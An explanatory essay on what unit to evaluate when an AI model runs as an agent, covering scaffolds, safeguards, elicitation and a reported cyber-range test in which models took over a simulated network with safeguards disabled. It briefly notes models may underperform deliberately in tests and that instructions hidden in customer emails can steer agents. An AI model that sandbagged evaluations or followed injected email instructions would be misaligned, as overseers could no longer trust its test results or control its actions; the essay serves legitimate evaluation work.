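# Choosing the system to evaluate when an AI model runs as an agent

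## The parts of a scaffolded agent and the boundaries that can be drawn

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act, such as by reading files, running commands, sending messages or paying out money. The model produces text. The software provides the tools, records earlier steps, starts further model runs for parts of the job, and pauses when a person must approve. Developers, government institutes and outside testers evaluate agents before and after release, and developers also write arguments that their agents are safe enough to use. Such a test or argument could be about the model alone, the model with its software, or both together with the staff who supervise them. Its subject is called the *unit of evaluation*, and the line between that unit and the surroundings of the test is the unit's *boundary*. Two testers who draw the boundary differently can report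 opposite findings on the same agent without either making a mistake.

### What the model does and what the scaffold adds

A language model takes in text and produces text, so a model that writes "your refund is on its way" has not issued a refund. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how text passes through the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software turns the prompt (all the text sent to the model) into tokens, which are integers standing for entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces more tokens, and software turns those back into text. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so Codex sends the conversation again each time.

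For testing purposes, the *model* is the trained weights (the numbers learned in training) and the settings used to run them. One such setting is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

The software that turns a model into an agent is its *scaffold*, or *harness*. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. Larger systems add *sub-agents*, which are separate model runs that the main agent starts and gives part of its task. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter test with four conditions. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, let the model change something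 outside itself, choose what enters and leaves the model's prompt, and include at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates.

"Harness" can be confusing because it also refers to an evaluation harness, the software outside the agent that gives it test tasks and scores the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from the agent harness and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the agent harness and model together. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) likewise treats a benchmark score as the result of pairing a model with an agent harness.

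A *safeguard* is a part added to prevent harm, such as an input filter, a permission check or a monitor that watches the agent's actions. De Macedo counts safeguards as part of the harness, and in the code they often are, but they need a separate name because testers often switch them off and leave the rest running. The glossary in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines safeguards more narrowly, as technical measures by AI developers that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. That would exclude a spending limit that a shop puts on its own agent.

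### A refund agent and one turn of its loop

Customer service is a favourite example in this literature. SGAISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, uses it to show how failures change as a model gains software around it. A bare model may invent a historical fact. A shop's chatbot may invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments may process the wrong refund. Take, then, an online shop whose agent answers refund requests. It has nine parts:

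- a model, which the shop rents from an AI company;
- a system prompt, the standing instructions in which the shop states its refund policy;
- an email reader, which fetches customers' messages;
- an order database, which the agent can search;
- a payment tool, which returns money to a customer's card;
- memory, a store of notes that lasts from one request to the next;
- a fraud-checking sub-agent, a separate run of the same model with its own instructions;
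- an output filter, which checks each outgoing message and blocks any that contains another customer's data;
- a person who approves refunds over $200.

That person is an *operator*, someone who directs, approves or supervises an agent's work.

Suppose a customer writes that a $240 coffee machine arrived broken. The agent then works through one turn of its loop.

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from the system prompt, a description of each tool, any relevant notes from memory, and the email.
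2. The model answers with a request in a fixed format: look up this order.
3. The scaffold runs the search. The model has no connection to the database and can only ask.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again.
5. The model asks for a fraud check. The scaffold starts the sub-agent, which returns its opinion as text, and the scaffold adds that to the prompt as well.
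6. The model requests a payment of $240. Because the sum is over $200, the scaffold halts and waits for the approver.
7. With the payment made, the model writes a reply to the customer and requests no further tool. That ends the turn. The filter checks the reply, the email goes out, and the scaffold writes a note to memory.

The steps follow Bolin's account of Codex, in which a single turn may contain hundreds of tool calls and ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call. The pause at step 6 follows OpenAI's developer documentation, in which the model chooses the action but the run waits until a person approves or rejects it.

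Several things in this sequence, including memory, look like the model's doing but are partly the scaffold's. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for a single call, and when a conversation nears that limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat memory as largely a matter of the scaffold, because the model can attend only to what the scaffold shows it. If the shop's scaffold drops the oldest messages from a long exchange, the model may never see that the customer has already had a refund, and the agent may issue a second one. They also point to the code that reads tool requests. If a request has a stray comma, a strict parser records a failure while a lenient one carries on, so whether the same output is scored as the model's failure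 depends on the scaffold.

What the agent says it did can also differ from what it did. Anthropic separates the *transcript*, the full record of a run, from the *outcome*, the state of the world at the end of it. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether the right sum reached the right card, regardless of what the agent told the customer by email.

The parts also differ in how much they depend on the model's compliance. By de Macedo's criterion, the $200 halt is a genuine control because the payment code stops regardless of what the model writes. The output filter is also a genuine control, but a line in the system prompt forbidding double refunds is not. This shop's fraud check isn't one either, because the main model reads the sub-agent's opinion as text and can request the payment anyway.

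### Four boundaries around the same agent

A tester could draw the boundary around this agent in at least four places. Whatever falls outside it becomes a test condition that the tester has to choose, imitate or leave out, and the result depends on that condition.

| Boundary | Inside | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights and the settings for running them | System prompt, tools, memory, sub-agent, filter and approver, all of which the tester may replace or remove |
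| The configuration | The model, the scaffold and the safeguards, each at a stated version | The emails, the order records, the notes already in memory, and how the approver answers |
| The trust boundary | The parts that hold the shop's data or act with its authority, including the payment credentials | What an outsider can put in an email, how many tries the outsider gets, and how the approver answers |
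| The deployment with its people | The configuration in use, with its customers, requests, data, approver and working rules | The period and market that the test covers, and events outside the shop |

Even when the system being evaluated is the model alone, the tester needs a scaffold, because the model cannot attempt a refund without one. The tester picks a scaffold for the test, and it may be nothing like the shop's. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through better scaffolds, prompts, budgets or training.

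A *configuration* is one model, one scaffold and one set of safeguards, each at a stated version. If the shop rewrites its system prompt, it has a new configuration. Only part of the approval step belongs to the configuration. The code that halts a payment over $200 is included as a safeguard, but the person who then clicks "approve" is not. A tester has to replace that person with a script that approves everything, a script that refuses everything, or a colleague playing the part. These three choices will give different totals of money wrongly paid. SGAISI advises evaluators to copy the production system's tools, guardrails, filters and memory, including past interactions that may affect its behaviour, and a test of a configuration has to get all of these right.

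A *trust boundary*, a term from security, is a line where data or commands pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. One runs between the shop and its incoming mail, because anyone can write to the shop, and what they write ends up in the same prompt as the shop's own instructions. Trust boundaries can also separate one tool from another. In Codex, as Bolin notes, the sandbox (a confined space for running commands) covers only Codex's own command tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

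The widest of the four boundaries encloses the *deployment*, which is a configuration in use, together with its users, tasks, data and oversight. The approver is inside this boundary, so if she approves 80 requests an hour and stops reading them by mid-afternoon, that is a finding about the unit under test. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural tests for agents, argues for a wider boundary of this kind, naming the "agent-in-environment" as the relevant unit.

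CAISI's official categories partly match this list. CAISI sorts controls for agents into model-level measures, system-level measures, and human oversight. One mismatch is that it puts tool restrictions under the agent system but network access permissions under human oversight, although software normally enforces both.

### Behaviour as a function of model, scaffold and context

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, offer a compact notation for all this:

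B = f(M, S, C)

The behaviour of the deployed system (B) depends on the model (M), the scaffold (S) and the context (C). The scaffold includes the prompt, memory, document retrieval, user interface and tools. The context covers the users, the kind of task and the arrangements for oversight. Any one of the three determines B only if the other two are fixed or make no difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues define M as the weights alone, but for testing it is convenient to include the run settings in M and the safeguards in S. Because an agent's output varies from run to run, B is better read as a range of behaviours with their frequencies than as a single act.

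Their example is two hospitals that use the same model to advise clinicians. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other has a scaffold that makes the model first ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers, but the second gives no definite answer until it has the missing facts. The model, M, is identical in both, so no test of M alone could distinguish the two systems.

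The letter f also leaves open how the three combine, and their effects need not add up. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three models under four system prompts and had two coders score 180 transcripts without knowing which prompt had produced each one. One prompt told the model to state its assumptions and uncertainties and to suggest checks. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how well the answer helped a user verify it, that prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 0.33 under all four prompts. Twelve relevant transcripts for each pairing of model and prompt are too few to rely much on the exact scores, but the contrast still shows that a scaffold's effect may have no single value across models.

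In the refund agent, M is the rented model. S is everything from the system prompt to the output filter, including the $200 halt. C is the customers, their requests and the approver. A claim about the model concerns M, given S and C. A claim about the configuration concerns M and S, and a claim about the deployment concerns all three. The trust boundary separates parts by who can tamper with them, so it does not match the divisions between M, S and C.

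### Three questions that a test may answer

People test agents for different reasons, and it is important to distinguish three questions: what is the most this model could do in anyone's hands, what will this product do, and is a given decision to release it safe?

Suppose the shop sends its own agent, exactly as configured, 200 invented emails asking for refunds that its policy forbids, and the agent issues no refunds. This is good evidence of how the product will handle such emails, but almost no evidence of the most the model could do. The AI company that built the model may worry that criminals could use it to defraud shops. The shop's test cannot settle that question, because the system prompt forbade improper refunds, the agent had no tools for opening false accounts, and nobody was trying to make the model commit fraud.

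Now suppose a research team gives the same model a web browser, a large budget and a scaffold built for the purpose, removes the filter, and finds that it extracts money from a mock shop in 3 of 50 attempts. This result sets a lower bound on the most the model could do, since a better scaffold might achieve more. It does not measure how often the shop's agent will overpay an honest customer.

Even a single set of runs can yield two different success rates. Anthropic describes an agent that succeeds at a task 75 percent of the time. Its chance of succeeding on all of three tries is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 percent. The higher figure is relevant to someone asking what the model can do at its best, and the lower one to a shop whose customers each expect a correct refund. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,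 Evaluation and Science similarly suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for judging risk.

For comparisons between models, Zhu and colleagues distinguish between which model contributes more under a fixed harness and which agent product performs best end to end. A fixed harness makes the comparison fair, but it may not show the most that any of the models can do, because it may suit one of them badly.

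Test results are only one input to the decision about whether a system is safe to release. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) separates evaluation, which finds out whether failures happen and how often, from risk assessment, which sets out the possible harms, their severity and likelihood, and what an organisation will accept. A release decision needs both. Developers sometimes set out their reasoning as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The evidence can combine several kinds of test. In a pilot programme called ARIA, the US standards institute NIST (2025) used model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and field testing with human testers.

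A clean result on the shop's 200 emails does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, which is 1.5 percent for 200 trials. If the shop receives 2,000 improper requests a month and they resemble the invented ones, the result is compatible with up to 30 wrong payments a month. The agent can pay up to $200 without approval, so the loss could reach $6,000. That might be minor for a large retailer but ruin a small one, even though the test result is the same for both. The small shop could lower the approval threshold to $50, which would cut the unapproved loss to at most $1,500 if the agent otherwise behaves as before. Strictly speaking, though, it would then be running a new configuration that the 200 emails did not test.

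## Evaluating the model under the strongest scaffold

An AI company has to decide whether to release a model before it knows most of the scaffolds customers will build around it. The shop's refund agent may be one of thousands of products running on the same weights, and some people will use those weights for purposes the company would never approve. The company therefore has good reason to treat the model as the unit of evaluation. The tester then chooses a scaffold for how well it brings out what the model can do.

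### The case for the model as the unit

Every deployment of a model uses the same weights, so a finding about the weights is relevant to the shop's refund agent, a coding assistant built from the same model, and whatever a criminal builds with it, while a finding about the shop's configuration covers only that shop. If the model can plan an attack on a computer network, the refund agent's model has that ability even though the shop's prompt and tools give it no occasion to use it.

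Other people may also build better scaffolds than the developer did, because improving a finished model costs far less than training one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques applied after the initial training, such as tools, prompting methods and agent scaffolds. They estimated each technique's "compute-equivalent gain", the factor by which the plain model's training compute would have to increase to reach the same score. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 and some were above 20, while fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. In one case, a small model with a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools beat a version of GPT-3 that had taken about 20 times as much compute to train.

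These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who had reason to pick benchmarks that made their techniques look good, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. But the point about cost doesn't depend on the exact figures, because far more organisations can write a scaffold than can train a leading model.

Developers publish safety frameworks that define levels of dangerous ability and the protections each level requires. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. To say that a model falls below such a threshold, the company has to show that nobody with access to the model could get it to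 perform above the threshold. That requires an upper limit on the model's ability, which neither its typical score nor its score inside the company's own product provides.

If all this is right, the company should test the model with the best scaffold it can find. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a 2026 paper on the governance of AI hacking tools, adds a practical reason, arguing that a test of the model is the only tool the provider has before release.

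### Why the best score found is only a lower bound

The quantity that the company wants is the model's highest score over all feasible scaffolds:

A(M) = max score(M, S), taken over every S in F

F is the set of feasible scaffolds, and score(M, S) is model M's average score on a fixed set of tasks when it runs in scaffold S. S includes the token budget and the number of attempts. It also includes any safeguards, so the highest-scoring scaffold will usually be one without them.

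No tester can try every scaffold in F. Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous for general release if it can succeed at 30 percent of a set of mock frauds. Its testers try three scaffolds, and a customer builds a fourth two months after release.

| Scaffold | Who tries it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A simple loop with a web browser | The company | 8% |
| The same, with ten times the token budget | The company | 15% |
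| The same again, with a sub-agent that criticises each plan | The company | 22% |
| A scaffold that carries notes from each failed attempt to the next | A customer | 41% |

Every measurement here is correct, but the company was wrong to conclude that its model was below the threshold. The tests showed that A(M), the maximum over all scaffolds, was at least 22 percent. They gave no upper limit, because a scaffold no one has tried might do much better. Trying more scaffolds can only raise the lower bound or leave it unchanged.

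A score above the threshold is therefore stronger evidence than a score below it. If the model had scored 35 percent with the third scaffold, the company would have known that it was over the threshold, regardless of what anyone built later. Because it scored 22 percent, the company still does not know whether a better scaffold would put it over.

This also answers part of an objection in *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited them. It cites a finding by the evaluator METR that elicitation can matter more than the model's version. The score does describe only the configuration tested, but a success there shows that the model can succeed. The result therefore supports the claim that the model can do at least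 this much, but not the claim that it can do no more. The second claim is even weaker if models sometimes underperform deliberately in tests, a possibility that *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* also raises.

### How testers elicit a model's ability

In its tests, OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of a model, according to the text of its framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Testers are to use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Even then, OpenAI regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

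*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the detail on what each kind of elicitation adds. It uses Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024 (anyone can download its weights), on practice security puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text. A full attempt at elicitation might go as follows.

1. The testers give the model the tools that the task needs, such as a browser, a command line and somewhere to keep notes. Without them, a failure may show only that the model had no browser.
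2. They raise the token budget and the number of steps allowed. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 rounds of interaction to 30, the success rate climbed, but by less and less. The agent often got stuck repeating one command, and long runs filled the context window. A larger budget can do little for a scaffold that has no way round either problem.
3. They let the agent try again. If it solves a task in 3 of 12 runs, the chance that five runs drawn from those twelve include at least one success is 1 − C(9,5)/C(12,5), or about 84 percent, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.
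4. They tune the prompt. Wei and colleagues had the model rewrite its own task prompt after each failure, and this found more solutions than plain repetition did.
5. They fine-tune the model. Training on only 33 of the model's own successful runs improved its results on tasks it had not seen. Longer training made its attempts more alike, so that extra tries gained less.
6. They remove the safeguards, by switching off filters and monitors and by using a version of the model that seldom refuses. Otherwise the test records a refusal as an inability.

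The last two steps make it less clear that the model is the unit, because a fine-tuned model has different weights from the one the company will release. It is sensible to count a variant if the people in the threat model could make or obtain it. OpenAI's framework does roughly this by calling for fine-tuning in the tests if the company will release the weights. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 drew a comparable line, as Wei and colleagues note, by covering models fine-tuned within a set amount of compute.

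Removing safeguards may matter most for the largest models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares what open models will do with their safeguards in place to what they can do without them. The gap widened with model size in both families it covers, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The evidence is thin, because both families are old and had limited safeguards, and because the measure of dangerous ability multiplies a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its score on harmless ones.

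Switching off the safeguards is also useful when testing a closed model, whose weights stay with the company, because open models may soon have similar abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by only four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Users can easily get round an open model's safeguards because nobody controls access to it. If the lag holds, testing today's closed model without safeguards gives a fair idea of what anyone could run next year.

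### The December 2026 cyber-range test

AISI applied this approach to three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for attack exercises, modelled on the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy. It wanted to see whether a model could discover and exploit a route on its own, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

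Each model started on a machine attached to the network, with no login credentials and a single instruction to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) give the main figures.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
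|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The "five hours" of the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's single fastest run, which cost about $50.

AISI tested the model, which in GPT-6.2 Astra's case was a pre-release version. It disabled the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff watched it, and neither people nor software responded to the intrusion. One layer of Windows protection was off because it worked badly inside the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

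AISI also misconfigured the range, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. In effect, the models began as attackers who already had a foothold. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test starting with and without a foothold separately.

This is strong evidence about the model. Before Astra was released, OpenAI had written that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for the model. A developer can say no more than that when it has neither a clear success nor an upper limit. AISI's runs supplied the successes, and AISI says they support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The support is strongest for an attacker who is already inside the network. An unmonitored network is also an easier target than the word "hardened" suggests, and the research organisation RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of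 novices* that cyber evaluations should include active defenders.

A better scaffold could not improve on 12 out of 12, but it might cut the cost or help the agent handle a harder network. Zorz reports that AISI says better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, but AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its score is not an upper limit on what it can do.

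The test is much weaker evidence about the product. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber requests, and it reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it still monitors. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent is not the success rate of an attack through the public product. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, which raises the chance of success. But a 15-hour intrusion needs a great many requests to get through, and OpenAI may notice the account before the intrusion is over. The $168 is the cost of running the model, without safeguards, against this one simulated network, so it does not show what breaking into a company with the public version would cost.

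### Putting limits on the set of scaffolds

One objection is that the set of scaffolds is open-ended, so "the maximum over all feasible scaffolds" has no definite value until someone defines "feasible". A scaffold could contain a finished attack program that the model only has to start. Almost any model would then get a high score, but the score would reflect the program rather than the model. A milder form of the same problem arises when a human expert steers the agent or a stronger model serves as its sub-agent. RAND saw a case in which one AI model saved time and money by building on another model's progress against a target, which makes it hard to say which model's ability the success measured.

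Wei and colleagues deal with this by limiting the adversary. Their imagined attacker has a fixed amount of computing and no outside help, so every improvement has to come from the model itself and from feedback on whether an attempt worked. The quantity to estimate becomes

A(M, b) = max score(M, S), taken over every S that costs at most b and uses no outside help

They set the budget b at 8 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, at a total cost of less than $36. The unimproved agent solved 58 percent of the test puzzles on a single try. Within the budget, the best method raised that rate by more than 40 percent in relative terms, to over 80 percent.

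Much of that gain depended on being able to try again. If the target can be reset or copied, an attacker can fail many times with little consequence. If the target keeps a record of failed attempts, as a login page does when it locks after several wrong passwords, the attacker may get only one real try and has to make any improvements beforehand, which takes more computing. Testers who report a budget-limited score should therefore state how many tries the target allows, as well as the budget and the help they ruled out.

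I think this is an improvement because it replaces a vague maximum with a question that two teams could both try to answer, but it still doesn't give an upper limit.

Wei and colleagues explored five ways of improving the agent and say these are only a small part of what could be tried. They advise testers to keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to show that it has. Even then, the score can understate what the agent could do. In their experiments, repeated attempts brought diminishing returns, but rewriting the prompt between attempts did better than repetition alone. Real attackers also have the outside help that the method excludes, and many could afford far more than $36.

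An upper limit therefore has to come partly from a forecast. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means starting protections before the model reaches the level of ability that would cause concern. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 10 percent of attempts, and treated the threshold as met once the model passed half of the tasks. In the mock-fraud example, suppose the company expects new scaffolds to raise scores by half over the next year. Its 22 percent would become 33 percent, so it should act at about 20 percent, not 30. The customer's scaffold reached 41 percent, so such a forecast can easily be too low. Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques yield less when developers combine them, but they leave open whether the total gain has a limit.

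The buffer can be smaller if the developer can correct its mistakes. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch how customers use the model, test it again when better scaffolds appear, and restrict access if the new score is too high. If it publishes the weights instead, it can still run the new test but cannot take the model back, so the buffer it chose before release has to cover every scaffold built afterwards.

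## Evaluating the configuration that is deployed

Even with a perfect estimate of the model's greatest ability, the online shop would not know whether the agent it has built will pay the wrong refund or show one customer another customer's data. That depends on the shop's prompt, tools, memory and filter as well as on the rented model. Some researchers and government bodies therefore want testers to evaluate the product, meaning one configuration with its safeguards switched on, in conditions close to real use.

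### Why a model cannot judge every request

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies the context in which the model will run. Their main example is phishing emails, which trick readers into opening a harmful link or attachment.

1. A phishing email can read exactly like an ordinary work email, with an urgent deadline and a link to click.
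2. The harmful part is the page behind the link, and the attacker has no need to show that page to the model.
3. The model therefore gets the same request from a phisher as from an honest marketer and has no basis for treating them differently.
4. It can refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones as well.

Suppose one in every 1,000 requests for a persuasive email with a link comes from a phisher. Whether the developer makes the model refuse 10 percent of these requests or 90 percent, the model will turn away 999 honest users for each phisher it stops. An email scanner has an advantage because it can check the link. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, in places like the email scanner. They add that a company hosting a model can review an account's whole history, perhaps hundreds of requests, which is much easier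 than judging each request alone.

They allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and for memorised copyrighted text. They originally included non-consensual intimate images, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person depicted consented. A developer may still reasonably have the model refuse all requests for nudes, because this would hurt honest users much less than refusing to write any email. The best place for a defence therefore depends on how much refusals would hurt honest users, as well as on whether the model has enough context to judge a request.

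The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents and other failures, but they do not work this out. They object to inferring from a model's good refusals that everything built on it is safe. They still see a use for testing models, and want red teams to build stronger attack pipelines and give early warning of what attackers could soon do, which is close to testing a model under its strongest scaffold.

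Agents weaken the phishing argument somewhat. If one agent writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords, the model has the missing context in its prompt and can refuse, though a careful attacker can split the job between several accounts. For these harder cases, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) suggests checking something harder to fake than the request, such as the user's institution. Safety systems that infer a user's purpose from the request are easy to fool because the attacker writes it. A product with this check could answer a question for a verified biologist and refuse it to everyone else, a difference that testing the model without the check would miss.

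Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied two months later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their general rule. He thinks that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context, and that developers have to work out which is best in each case.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Training a model to ignore instructions hidden in customers' emails could make thousands of agents safer, which is a good reason to intervene on the model. But the shop still could not conclude that its own agent was safe, because the agent's payment tool might have no spending limit. O'Keefe's position is strongest for harms that begin with the model rather than the user. A model that tends to lie about its own work may do so in many products, and the argument about missing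 context does not apply to that tendency.

### What the non-identifiability argument proves

Vishwarupe and colleagues use the two hospitals described earlier to make a more formal argument about identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of the kind available could determine the quantity of interest.

1. Both hospitals use the same model, M.
2. A test that observes only M must therefore give the same result, T(M), for both.
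3. Because their scaffolds differ, the two systems behave differently.
4. No rule that takes T(M) as its only input can correctly predict two different behaviours.

The argument is valid, and a larger or better test of the model would not get round it.

But the hospital example is invented, so it does not show that the difference between deployments is large. A tester always runs the model in some scaffold and assumes that the result roughly holds in others. Suppose the model pays 2 percent of improper refund requests in the tester's scaffold. The assumption is harmless if the rate is between 1.9 and 2.1 percent in every scaffold that shops use, but if it ranges from 0.1 to 20 percent, the test is of little use to any particular shop. Gringras has tested by experiment which of these is closer to the truth.

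Tests of the configuration are also limited because they fix the model and the scaffold but usually simulate the context. They can't distinguish between two shops that run identical agents for different customers. Studies of people using AI examine the real context more directly.

### The benchmark audit and the stress test

Vishwarupe and colleagues support the argument with two studies. In the first, two outside coders read the papers and documentation for 16 benchmarks and scored each benchmark on eight dimensions. They gave a 0 if the benchmark did not measure the dimension, a 1 if it measured it partly or incidentally, and a 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. The tallies of their scores are as follows.

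| What the benchmark measures | Benchmarks scoring 1 or 2 | Benchmarks scoring 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying an incomplete request | 6 | 1 |
| Letting the user steer how the work is done | 1 | 0 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track of earlier turns | 7 | 4 |
| Building a shared understanding | 6 | 2 |
| Who does the work of correcting mistakes | 2 | 1 |
| Adapting to a particular user | 2 | 1 |
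| Realistic workflow and oversight | 11 | 1 |

The source of a benchmark's data matters less than how the benchmark scores responses. WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations but scores a single reply against a checklist, so it received only 2 points out of 16. The benchmark closest to the refund agent is τ-bench, which tests tool-using agents that deal with a user under a company's policies. It received 8 points, tied with one other benchmark for the highest total.

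The audit is better evidence about chatbot benchmarks than about agent benchmarks, because it omits well-known tests of tool-using agents such as AgentDojo and AgentHarm. Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept that a rubric from another field would give different results. Some of the scores are open to question. The zero for helping users check answers depends on one disputed case, which the coders settled by taking the lower score, and MMLU-Pro got partial credit for realistic workflow even though it is a multiple-choice exam.

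The second study is the stress test described earlier, in which Claude and GPT-4o responded very differently to a prompt about helping the user verify the answer. Of the other three prompts, one set up a plain chatbot, one told the model to clarify the request first, and one told it to propose a plan and wait for confirmation. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt. Twelve questions left out something important. The other three were complete and were included to test whether the model would ask for clarification or add checks unnecessarily. The table gives the average score, from 0 to 2, for helping the user check the answer to an incomplete question.

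| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Only Claude's scores changed by a statistically significant amount, and each prompt mostly had its intended effect on them. The planning prompt, for example, raised Claude's score for letting the user steer the work from 0 to 1.50. Llama scored highest on verification with the plain prompt and much lower with the prompt meant to improve it, although with so few transcripts this pattern could be chance (p = 0.063).

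The "scaffolds" in this test were only system prompts, with no tools, memory or sub-agents, and the coders scored three of the eight dimensions. None of the scores measures harm. Vishwarupe and colleagues also include a sample conversation in which GPT-4o gets full marks under the verification prompt, far above its average in the blinded test. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) cites findings more directly related to safety: adding document retrieval to a model, or making small changes to its system prompt, made it less safe.

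The stress test also undermines one of Vishwarupe and colleagues' own rules, that evidence from a lower level, such as the model, gives an upper bound for claims about a higher level, such as the deployment. Claude scored far higher with the verification prompt than as a plain chatbot, so the plain score was not an upper bound. A scaffold can make a product better or worse than the bare model.

### Stating what a result covers

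Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a system is aligned should publish an "alignment profile" instead of a single score. The profile has six rows, and "not measured" is an acceptable entry. After its test with 200 invented emails, the shop might fill it in like this.

| Row | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Interaction: how the agent handles a refund request from start to finish |
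| Evidence about the model | The AI company's published training method and test scores |
| Evidence about the interaction | No improper refunds in 200 requests; help for customers in checking a decision: not measured |
| Scaffold | Held fixed: prompt, tools, memory and filter as of 1 December |
| Context | Invented emails in English; a script that approves every payment over $200 |
| Scope of the claim | This model and scaffold, for English requests of the kinds tested |

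The last row, the scope-of-claim statement, replaces "our agent is safe" with a sentence naming the model, scaffold and context that the evidence covers. If the shop opens a French site, readers can see from the profile that the test did not cover it. The profile cannot force a company to measure anything, and a company could write "not measured" in every awkward row. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think a reviewer would then notice a broad claim with no evidence for it.

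### Singapore's procedure for testing a system

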